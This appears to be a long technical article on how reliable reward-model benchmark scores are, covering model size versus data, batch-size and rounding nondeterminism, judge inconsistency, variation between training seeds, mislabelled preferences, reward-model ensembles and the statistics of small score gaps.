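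The paper also reports accuracy for ordinary reward models at 7B and 72B, trained without the StackExchange data. The table shows the average of RewardBench's four main sections and, separately, scores on two harder tests. All the scores are adjusted for style, so they aren't comparable with leaderboard scores.

| Training data | RewardBench, 7B → 72B | RM-Bench maths, 7B → 72B | MMLU-Pro knowledge questions, 7B → 72B |
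|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 89.3 → 92.9 | 70.7 → 72.8 | 63.6 → 70.2 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 89.8 → 93.0 | 72.1 → 73.7 | 65.6 → 72.4 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 91.6 → 93.1 | 76.6 → 87.8 | 68.0 → 79.0 |

Results on the harder tests suggest that model size matters more with more training data, with gains of 11 points when trained on the largest dataset. On RewardBench, the gain from size falls from 3.6 points to 1.5 as training data increases, probably because scores were already near the top of the scale. On a test of harmlessness, however, the 72B model scored below the 7B model with all three datasets, by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

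### Size compared with data and base model

Several other changes raise RewardBench 2 scores by as much as a ninefold increase in size, or more.

| Change | Model | Before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 70B | Tulu 3 SFT | 68.2 → 72.2 | 4.0 |
| 8B to 70B | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 72.8 → 76.1 | 3.3 |
| Raw base model to chat version | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9 → 72.8 | 7.9 |
| Raw base model to chat version | Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2 → 73.3 | 5.1 |
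| Skywork data added to Tulu data | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 → 72.8 | 3.4 |
| Skywork data added to Tulu data | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 → 73.3 | 9.6 |
| First Skywork data to Skywork-Reward-V2 data | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 → 84.1 | 11.0 |
| One pass through the data to two | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 60.0 → 63.5 | 3.5 |

The largest gain in the table comes from replacing the data behind the first Skywork 8B model. Precise Instruction Following rose by 24 points, although in Malik and colleagues' comparisons it had fallen slightly as models got larger. The new dataset was far larger and more carefully selected, and the selection seems to have been essential. In an earlier experiment, the Skywork team found that adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no improvement, whereas scores kept rising as they added filtered pairs. They also trained an experimental 8B model on the selected pairs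 plus the discarded ones, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in the discarded pairs. It scored 86.5, so 84.1 is not the limit for a classifier of this size.

When the main dataset is small, extra data can also raise scores about as much as extra parameters. Wang and colleagues' 7B model averaged 89.3 on RewardBench when trained only on HelpSteer2. Training it on the StackExchange pairs before HelpSteer2 raised the average to 93.0, about the same as the 72B model trained on HelpSteer2 alone. With the two larger datasets, the same step added only 0.7 points.

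The base model matters even among models of similar size. Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 chat models, from 0.5B to 10.3B, on versions of HelpSteer2. In each of three size groups, the best model beat the Llama model by 3 to 14 percentage points on RewardBench. But the size groups are broad. Gemma 2 2B, which leads Llama 3.2 1B by 14.3 points with the Bradley-Terry loss, has about twice as many parameters. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B are closer in size. Qwen leads by 13.6 points with the Bradley-Terry loss but by only 3.1 when both models learn to predict ratings, so the value of a better base model depends heavily on the training method.

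Chat training before reward-model training clearly helps, but it is less clear which stages matter. Ahrabian and colleagues got 72.9 on RewardBench starting from the raw Llama 3.1 8B and 84.2 starting from Tulu 3 SFT. The score fell to 81.6 with the DPO version of Tulu 3 and to 80.2 with the final version, which had also been through reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found no such decline on RewardBench 2, where the three Tulu versions scored 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7, in the same order. The studies used different training data and benchmarks, and either could explain the disagreement.

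### Size gaps that one run cannot settle

Most of these comparisons use one reported model at each size, and training the same recipe again gives a somewhat different score. Malik and colleagues list two Llama 3.1 8B classifiers trained with the same data, learning rate and number of passes, which scored 72.9 and 71.9. Two Tulu classifiers with matching settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. Two pairs are too few to estimate the spread, but they show that scores can differ by about a point with no change in model size.

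The 1.7-point gain from Tülu 2 7B to 13B is therefore too small to interpret by itself, as are CodeScaler's 1.2-point gain from 4B to 8B and the 1.6-point difference between the best and worst Qwen1.5 models. The gains from 8B to 70B on RewardBench 2 are more convincing because the 70B model scores higher in all three comparisons, though these data don't establish whether the typical gain is closer to two points or five. The 17-point difference between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models in the Skywork series is far too large for an unlucky run to explain.

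Using more benchmarks only partly solves the problem. The Qwen3 8B model beats the 4B model on all seven benchmarks in the Skywork paper, by 1.5 points on average, so it probably wasn't just lucky with one set of questions. But all seven results come from the same two trained models, and an unusually poor training run for the 4B model would affect every benchmark. Ruling that out would require training both sizes several times.

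## One model, several scores: the batch-size incident

A reward model's score can change even without retraining. Ai2 added a command-line tool to RewardBench that measures a reward model's accuracy on any preference dataset. A user then reported that the results depended on the batch size, the number of texts the model processes at once. The user tested Beaver-7B-cost on 985 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and got an accuracy of 0.429 with a batch size of 1, 0.476 with 2 and 0.480 with 3. Nathan Lambert describes the search for the cause in *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects.

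Those scores correspond to 423, 469 and 473 correct pairs. Batching is only meant to save time, and the model should score each text independently. Yet changing the batch size from 1 to 3 moved the score by 5 points, more than going from 8B to 70B parameters did on RewardBench 2. The low accuracy is less surprising, because Beaver-7B-cost is a cost model. It gives higher scores to more harmful answers, so there is little reason to expect its scores to match general chat preferences.

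### Faults in the software

Lambert's team found several problems, not all of which affected Beaver. In one test, they ran five copies of the same text in a single batch through a reward model based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. The scores should have been identical but ranged from −1.98 to −2.74. A model with a different architecture gave all five copies −1.11. Hugging Face's software library handled batches incorrectly for DeBERTa and gave no warning.

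Truncation, which cuts off texts that exceed a length limit, caused another problem. A classifier takes its score from a single token, normally a special marker at the end of the answer. With one Mistral-based reward model, truncation removed that marker from two of the five texts in a batch, so the software could not determine where to read the score.

Padding can cause a similar error. All texts in a batch must have the same length, so the software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. Many models use the same token as filler and as the end marker, so software that searches for the marker may stop in the wrong place. A text scored alone needs no filler, which is one way batch size can affect the result. The team turned truncation off and put the filler on the left, so the end of the answer is always the last token.

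The side on which padding is added shouldn't matter much if the software handles it correctly. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that switching sides changed a 6.9B reward model's average score by only 0.0005, although larger changes in individual scores could cancel out in the average. Padding is riskier in older designs that number tokens by their place in the padded text. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small text classifiers and varied how they ran them. Changing the padded length changed the predicted label in about one in five comparisons for the left-padded GPT-2 models. It changed no labels in a left-padded Qwen3 model, which represents positions differently, so most recent reward models are probably safe from this fault.

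The user had also run Beaver with the wrong chat template (the markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins). Correcting the template raised the average score of chosen answers from about 2.7 to 3.6 but lowered accuracy at batch size 1 from 46.6% to 45.2%, so a higher benchmark score doesn't prove that the setup is right.

The last fault is having the wrong number of outputs. Hugging Face's standard classifier can produce a score for each of several classes, but an ordinary reward model needs only one score. Many published reward models produce more, some because they rate several qualities separately and others because they are misconfigured. In a misconfigured model, it is unclear which score is the reward. The small OpenAssistant model that did so well on RewardBench's maths pairs is one of the misconfigured models.

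### What remained after the fixes

The table shows how many of the 985 pairs each model got right at different batch sizes. All rows except the last include the changes to truncation and padding.

| Reward model | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 5 | Batch 20 | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, correctly implemented model | 753 | – | – | 759 | 764 | 11 |
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 581 | – | – | 590 | 591 | 10 |
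| Beaver, correct template | 445 | – | 453 | 449 | 454 | 9 |
| Beaver, wrong template | 459 | 471 | 472 | 460 | 458 | 14 |
| Beaver, wrong template, no fixes | 425 | – | – | 470 | – | 45 |

The strong model's accuracy rose from 0.764 to 0.776, a net change of 11 pairs. Its scores rise with batch size, but Beaver's go up and down, so larger batches don't seem reliably better.

Truncation and padding caused most of the original swing. With the wrong template, moving from batch size 1 to 5 changed Beaver's result by 45 pairs before the fixes and by one pair afterwards. The average margin before the fixes was almost the same at both batch sizes, about −0.09, which suggests that many of the 45 pairs were ties. If a long prompt filled the length limit, truncation would have removed both answers and left two identical texts. At batch size 1 these would get the same score, which counts as a miss.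 In a larger batch, rounding differences could break the ties, and the chosen answer would score higher in about half of them. Lambert's team did not test this explanation, but it would account for a large change in accuracy with almost no change in scores.

Lambert concludes in his Interconnects post that most accuracy results have an unavoidable error of 1 to 3%. The first three rows of the table vary by about one point, so the lower end of that range seems more realistic for a properly set up model.

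### Rounding and the order of additions

Even correct software can give slightly different scores, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and the second addition gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

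A language model performs billions of additions for each text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that graphics processors divide up this work differently for different batch sizes to keep all their cores busy, which changes the order of the additions. Repeating the calculation with exactly the same batch gives the same result. But someone using a model through a shared server can't control how many other requests arrive at the same moment, so the results look random to them.

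The effect depends heavily on the number format. Many models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format whose representable values are about 0.016 apart between 2 and 4, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) measured the effect on 225 questions for which Qwen3-4B scored the possible answers. Raising the batch size from 1 to 8 typically changed a score by 0.25, and by at most 1.75. This changed five of the chosen answers under one selection method and six under another, some for the better and some for the worse. In the paper, any difference of up to three questions, or 1.3 points, counts as noise.

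The 32-bit format FP32 is far more stable. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026), a reward model's scores at batch sizes 1 and 8 differed by at most 0.0016 on a GPU and not at all on a CPU. Kasa and colleagues found that changing the batch size in FP32 never changed a classifier's label. Lambert's team found that higher precision helped but didn't remove the variation, so their setup may have had other faults.

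### Why only near-ties flip

These invented scores show how rounding affects accuracy. No score moves by more than 0.03 between the two runs.

| Pair | Batch 1: chosen, rejected | Margin | Batch 8: chosen, rejected | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20, 1.10 | 3.10 | 4.17, 1.13 | 3.04 | right → right |
| 2 | 2.50, 2.47 | 0.03 | 2.48, 2.50 | −0.02 | right → wrong |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.84 | −0.04 | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.02 | wrong → right |
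| 4 | 1.30, 3.60 | −2.30 | 1.33, 3.58 | −2.25 | wrong → wrong |

If no score moves by more than δ, no margin can move by more than 2δ. Here, only pairs with margins between −0.06 and 0.06 could flip, so pairs 1 and 4 could not. Accuracy is 50% in both runs even though half the results changed. Similarly, the strong model's net change of 11 pairs could come from 11 flips in one direction, or from 20 in one direction and 9 in the other.

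The strong model's average margin was about 2.6. If its margins follow a bell curve with that average and a spread that matches its accuracy, about 17 of the 985 pairs have margins within 0.1 of zero. An error of 0.05 in each score could flip any of those 17. If the errors were as small as the FP32 reward model's 0.0016, the expected number of pairs at risk would be less than one.

Lambert suggested that better reward models would have larger margins and so be less sensitive to noise. This pattern doesn't appear in the three models with the fixes and no known template error. Their average margins were about 2.6, 0.8 and −0.2, but the number of pairs they ranked correctly varied by 11, 10 and 9. The average margin is a poor guide to noise sensitivity because it depends on the scale of the scores and doesn't show how many pairs have margins close to zero.

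### Two sets of scores for RewardBench 2

Small score differences also appear in published results. Malik and colleagues list RewardBench 2 scores for the same 17 reward models in two tables in their paper, and 12 of the scores differ. Most of the differences are 0.1 or 0.2 points, but one model has 42.0 in one table and 41.4 in the other. They don't explain the differences. A second run with different settings would be enough to produce them, though the team may have changed something else.

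The models rank in the same order in both tables, but the gap between two of them halves. The two Llama 3.1 8B classifiers with matching training settings score 72.9 and 71.9 in one table, which looked like a one-point effect of retraining. In the other table, the same two models score 72.6 and 72.1 without any retraining.

### Judges that change their verdicts

A generative judge's verdicts can vary for more reasons than a classifier's scores, including the random sampling of its text. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that question. These disagreements were concentrated in a minority of questions, and the median rate across questions was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. The answers were deliberately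 close in quality, so a benchmark with clearer differences should produce fewer reversals.

A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers. When Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, which is unlikely to be chance, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17.

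Setting the temperature to zero makes the judge choose its most probable token at every step. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that two Qwen3 judges were about equally inconsistent at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. Its measure of inconsistency is an average over a whole benchmark, so it could stay the same while individual verdicts changed.

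Rounding differences can still change generated text at temperature zero, and one changed token can change everything after it. Thinking Machines sent Qwen3 235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

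Such changes have more chances to affect the final answer when a model reasons at length. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, the standard deviation of a 7B reasoning model's accuracy was 9.15 points on the AIME 2024 maths competition but only 1.04 points on a 500-problem maths test. AIME has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. In FP32, the standard deviations fell to zero and 0.12 points. These models were solving problems rather than judging answers, but a judge that reasons before giving a verdict generates text in the same way.

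*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured the effect on judges directly. Four judges, run at temperature zero with no version changes, compared fixed answers from ten chatbots with a reference model's. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times on Google's cloud service. The table shows how often, in percent, two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
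|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94 | 5.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16 | 9.71 |

Evaluators therefore have to measure repeatability for each judge. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. In a smaller trial, swapping the order of the answers left the disagreement rate almost unchanged. Judging each pair in both orders can thus correct a preference for the first answer without making the verdicts repeatable.

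Much of this noise cancels out in a total. Gemini's top five chatbots were the same in every run, although two closely matched Llama models lower down swapped places in four of the ten. Sonnet 4.5 was less steady, and its top three differed in more than half of the comparisons between runs. As a rough illustration for a reward-model benchmark, suppose a judge changes 5% of its verdicts, or 50 items, between two runs of a 1,000-item test. If each change is as likely to help as to hurt, the score will typically move by about √50, or 7 items, which is 0.7 points. With a judge as steady as Haiku, the score would move by about 0.1 points.

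Repeating the test and taking a majority vote reduces the noise but can require many runs. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 votes per question to match the 50-vote majority 95% of the time.

### Making a run repeatable

The simplest precaution is to run one text at a time in a fixed number format on the same hardware. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that output at temperature zero repeated exactly under these conditions, but switching between two 16-bit formats changed it. Running one text at a time is slow. Batch-invariant software can process texts in batches because it always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines used it for the Feynman request, all 1,000 answers were identical.

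In Thinking Machines' speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with an early version of batch-invariant software, or 42 after some improvements. *Detent* (2026) found that the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal. Its own method runs at close to normal speed by fixing which calculation routines the software uses. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed size, and processes 15% to 324% more text in a given time than batch-invariant software. Yuan and colleagues store the model in 16 bits to save memory but calculate in FP32, which makes differences rare without ruling them out.

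These methods make a score repeatable but not more accurate. A deterministic run gives a near-tied pair the same result every time, even if that result depends on rounding and could change with a different processor or software version. Running a classifier at several batch sizes with ordinary software shows how many pairs are that close, which a single deterministic run can't show.

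## Ten reward models trained the same way

Deterministic software can make a trained reward model return the same scores every time. But training the model again with a new seed produces a different model that makes some different mistakes.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models built on Gemma-2B-IT, a small chat model from Google. They first trained one complete reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs. Then they froze the language model and added nine more reward heads, the linear layers that output the scores. They trained all ten heads together for half a pass through the same data. This took 7 hours, compared with 51 for the first model, because the ten heads have only 20,480 weights in total.

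For each chosen answer in RewardBench's four main sections, the variance of the ten scores ranged from about 3 to 14, with a median above 3 in each section. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, which is large on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a 2-point margin between two answers corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

### Variance in scores and variance in accuracy

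Adding a constant to a model's scores doesn't change its rankings, so ten models could differ widely in their scores and still have identical accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also calculated the variance of the margins. This was substantial too, so the models' scores differ by more than constants. They could still differ in scale, as in this invented example.

| Reward model | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
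|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B (A's scores times 3) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| C (A's scores times 5) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The chosen answer's scores have a variance of 9 and the margins have a variance of 4, yet the three models rank every pair of answers the same way. Real heads probably differ less in scale, because the Bradley-Terry loss penalizes overconfidence. Some pairs probably also change order, but the paper's analysis of the ten heads doesn't include accuracies, so we don't know how many.

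The design also limits what we can conclude about ordinary retraining. All ten heads share one language model and are trained on the same examples in the same order, so they differ mainly in their starting weights. Fitting a linear head to a frozen model with this loss is a convex problem, so it has no separate local optima, and longer training should make the heads' margins converge. Much of the disagreement may therefore be left over from the random starting weights. But ten complete training runs could differ in ways that heads on one frozen model cannot.

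Banerjee and colleagues used the disagreement to make PPO more cautious. Their version multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting policy by the variance of the ten scores. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each method, and 29% of the ordinary ones ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of the cautious ones. But the variances were typically above 3, so the cautious version also had a much stronger penalty overall. A fairer test would give ordinary PPO an equally strong penalty.

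### How much accuracy changes between runs

The table adds RM-Bench scores for the two pairs of matching 8B classifiers from Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results. It also includes a third pair, two 70B models with matching settings, from the Allen Institute for AI's notes on a released model.

| Base model | RewardBench 2, first run | RewardBench 2, second run | RM-Bench, first run | RM-Bench, second run |
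|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 60.0 | 59.1 | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 71.9 | 70.1 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 75.7 | – | – |

In both 8B pairs, the run with the higher RewardBench 2 score has the lower RM-Bench score, so neither run is clearly better. The 70B runs differ by only 0.4 points overall, partly because differences between domains cancel. The first run is about a point ahead on Safety and on Focus but slightly behind on Factuality and Maths.

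Dividing the difference between a pair's scores by √2 gives an estimate of the standard deviation between runs. For the two 8B pairs combined, the estimate is 0.67 points. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both recipes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 4.2 points. Adding the 70B pair lowers the estimate to 0.57 and narrows the interval to between 0.3 and 2.1. Three pairs are too few to show whether one-point gaps are typical or three-point gaps are also common.

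The recipes may not even match. Malik and colleagues' table includes another Tulu classifier with the same listed settings as the 60.0 and 59.1 runs, but it scores 6.1. It is one of the models trained on reversed preferences, which the settings column doesn't show. The other runs could also differ in smaller ways that the table doesn't list. Inference noise also contributes to the score differences, since the gap between the two Llama 8B models was half as large in the paper's other set of scores.

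Studies designed to measure the spread are more informative. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which introduces a method for choosing which answers to label, trained a reward model with five seeds and tested each version on RewardBench 2. It reports a spread of about 0.011 overall and 0.072 on one of the benchmark's six domains. If these are standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 1, they equal 1.1 and 7.2 points. The overall score is the average of the six domains, so a spread of 7.2 points in one domain would by itself produce a spread of 1.2 points overall. That domain could account for nearly all the variation in the overall score.

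Eisenstein and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different seeds, then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of their accuracy on held-out data similar to the training data.

| Size | Summaries | Helpfulness | Factual consistency |
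|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

These spreads are small, but they can reverse a close comparison. On helpfulness, the 3-billion-parameter models lead the 770-million-parameter ones by 0.7 points on average. If scores at each size follow a bell curve, someone who trained one model of each size would find the smaller one ahead about one time in six. On summaries, where the average lead is 2.1 points, that would happen about one time in forty.

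*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned language models with different seeds while keeping the data, settings and test fixed. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report. These were not reward models, so the ratio may not carry over.

### Wrong labels shrink margins before they reduce accuracy

Accuracy can also hide a real change in the training data. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and then justify their choices. In some trials, the page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected, and they missed the swap 91% of the time. Many preference labels may therefore be unstable.

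Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to see how bad labels affect reward models. Wu used five seeds for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and three for Gemma 2 2B, and tested all the models on the same 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. The middle columns of the table give DeBERTa's results, and the last column gives a calculated example.

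| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost, points | Preferences that differ from the clean model's | Ideal margin for a 90% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 2.5 | – | 1.05 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% | 0 |

The example shows why margins fall first. Suppose 90% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and a fraction s of all labels are swapped at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

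p′ = (1 − s) · 0.9 + s · 0.1

With 20% of labels swapped, p′ is 0.74. The margin from a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model would therefore fall from 2.20 to 1.05, but A would still score higher, as it would at any swap rate below 50%. In Wu's experiment, DeBERTa's average margin halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and Gemma's halved at about 33%.

Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged. That is fair for the 0.9-point loss at 10%, but less so for the losses of 2.5 and 4.5 points, which are larger than many gaps on leaderboards. The loss at 10% is about the size of the gap between the two Tulu runs on RewardBench 2, so a developer with one model trained on clean labels and one trained on slightly corrupted labels could easily mistake the damage for ordinary variation between runs.

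Many individual decisions can also change even when accuracy changes little. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed about 970 of the 8,552 preferences. Roughly 520 went from right to wrong and 450 from wrong to right, a net loss of fewer than 80 correct preferences. Wu gives no comparable figure for two models trained on clean labels with different seeds, so retraining alone may account for some of the 970 reversals.

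Which pairs are mislabeled also matters. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins erased nearly all of what the reward models had learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This is worrying because people are more likely to mislabel close pairs than obvious ones.

Wu also used the models for best-of-N sampling and scored the chosen responses with a clean reward model. When half the labels were wrong, best-of-N was no better than a random choice, even though the corrupted model's own scores kept rising with N. But accuracy had already fallen to chance at that point, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown this failure.

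### Equal accuracy, different choices

Two reward models can have the same accuracy and still disagree often. Suppose each gets 70 of 100 pairs right. They agree on every pair if they make the same 30 mistakes, disagree on about 42 if their mistakes are independent, and disagree on 60 if their mistakes never overlap.

Training data only partly determine how a reward model behaves, which researchers call underspecification. If good answers in the data tend to be both detailed and well organized, one model may learn to rely on detail and another on organization. The two models will have similar accuracy on a test drawn from the same data, but they will give different scores when a policy writes detailed but disorganized answers.

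Eisenstein and colleagues found such divergence among their T5 reward models, even though the models had similar accuracies. Two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time, at all three model sizes and for both summaries and helpfulness. Disagreement grew as RLHF changed the policy, particularly with a weak KL penalty.

Models that shared a pretrained base agreed more with each other because they tended to overrate the same answers, not because they were more accurate. Models from other pretraining runs scored those answers lower. Reward-model developers normally start every run from the same downloaded base model, so they repeat only the fine-tuning and miss the variation from pretraining.

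### Combining several runs

If separate runs make different mistakes, combining them should cancel some of the errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models that differed only in the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data. They compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. The last of these is

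combined score = mean − λ · variance

The invented scores below show how the choice matters, with λ set to 0.5, the value that worked best in their best-of-N tests.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 8.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −1.5 |

One model greatly overrates B, which is enough for B to win on the mean. The other two methods choose A.

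Coste's team used a 7B reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, both to label the training pairs and to grade the selected answers. In best-of-N sampling, ensembles improved results by up to about 30% over single reward models, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those label errors, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious methods did not. In PPO, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization.

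Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion two months later, using human preference data for summaries and helpfulness. Summaries chosen by 3-billion-parameter reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretrained base, and 90% with five from different pretraining runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which may have inflated all three win rates.

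No ensemble removed errors that all its members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Coste and colleagues' cautious methods depend on disagreement among members, so they offer little protection when every member overrates the same kind of answer.

An ensemble also has to run every member on every answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *WARM* by averaging the models' weights into a single reward model. This works only if the runs start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their weights close enough to average. The fine-tuning runs used different data orders and slightly different settings.

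Averaging weights gave about the same accuracy as averaging scores on ordinary test data, but it did better on unfamiliar summaries after training with 25% of labels swapped. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging scores scales the feature's contribution by p, while averaging weights scales it by p². Weight averaging therefore multiplies the contribution of a feature that 90% of runs learn by 0.81, and that of a feature that 20% learn by 0.04. Features that help a model memorize wrong labels tend to vary between runs, so weight averaging suppresses them.

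Averaging two runs trained on clean labels raised accuracy by less than one point. But a policy trained with an average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single model 79.4% of the time, as judged by the language model that had supplied the training labels. Averaging ten did not raise peak performance further, possibly because the four additional models were less accurate. Averaging also keeps biases that the models share, such as a preference for long summaries, and it can't use the more varied models from separate pretraining runs.

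### The bonus from reporting the best run

A team that trains several reward models and publishes only the highest score makes its recipe look better than it is. Suppose scores from repeated runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n runs will exceed the recipe's true average by c(n) · σ on average, where

c(n) = n ∫ z · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the probability of falling below z. For each possible score z, the formula combines the chance that one run lands there with the chance that all the others fall below it. The table shows the results for σ = 0.6 points, close to the estimate from the three RewardBench 2 pairs, and σ = 1.1 points, the apparent spread in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

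| Runs | c(n) | Average bonus if σ = 0.6 | Average bonus if σ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

If two teams used the same recipe, but one reported the best of ten runs and the other reported its only run, the first would score 0.9 to 1.7 points higher on average. The same problem arises when researchers try eight loss functions once each and declare the one with the highest score the best.

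Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, and their main comparison of base models and datasets reports the top result for each pair "across hyperparameters and seeds". Part of the advantage from choosing the top result should carry over to new training runs, because it comes from a better learning rate rather than a lucky seed. For the Tulu 8B model with Tulu data, nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes scored between 49.8 and 63.5, a range far too wide to be mainly luck.

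Unequal numbers of attempts, such as the extra settings tried at 8B, can still distort the comparison. If there were ten comparable runs at 8B and three at 70B, and σ were 0.6, the 8B score would gain an extra 0.4 points. That is much smaller than the 70B models' lead of 2.7 to 4.0 points, but it would matter when comparing two similar datasets.

For someone who downloads the winning model, its lead can be partly real, because a lucky seed can produce a better reward model and the user gets that exact model. But the winning run may also have suited the particular questions on the test, and that part of its lead would disappear on new ones. Developers can keep that part out of the reported score by choosing the run on one set of questions and scoring it on another. Anyone who wants to judge the training recipe also needs the average over all the runs.

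## Is a gap of one or two points real? A worked comparison

In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, the Skywork classifier ranks first with a score of 84.1, and the judge LMUnit ranks second with 82.1. The standard error estimates how much a score typically varies with the choice of questions, and readers can calculate it from the published accuracies and question counts.

### The standard error of the top score

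For a model that gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is

SE = √(p · (1 − p) / n)

The Skywork classifier gets 84.6% of the 475 Factuality items right, so its standard error there is √(0.846 · 0.154 / 475) = 0.017, or 1.7 points. The overall score is the plain average of six domains, so its standard error is

SE(average) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE₆²) / 6

| Domain | Items | Accuracy | Standard error, points | Share of the overall variance |
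|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 1.7 | 6% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 66.3 | 3.7 | 33% |
| Maths | 183 | 77.6 | 3.1 | 23% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 1% |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 3.9 | 35% |
| Average | 1,865 | 84.1 | 1.08 | 100% |

If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The top score is therefore 84.1 ± 2.1.

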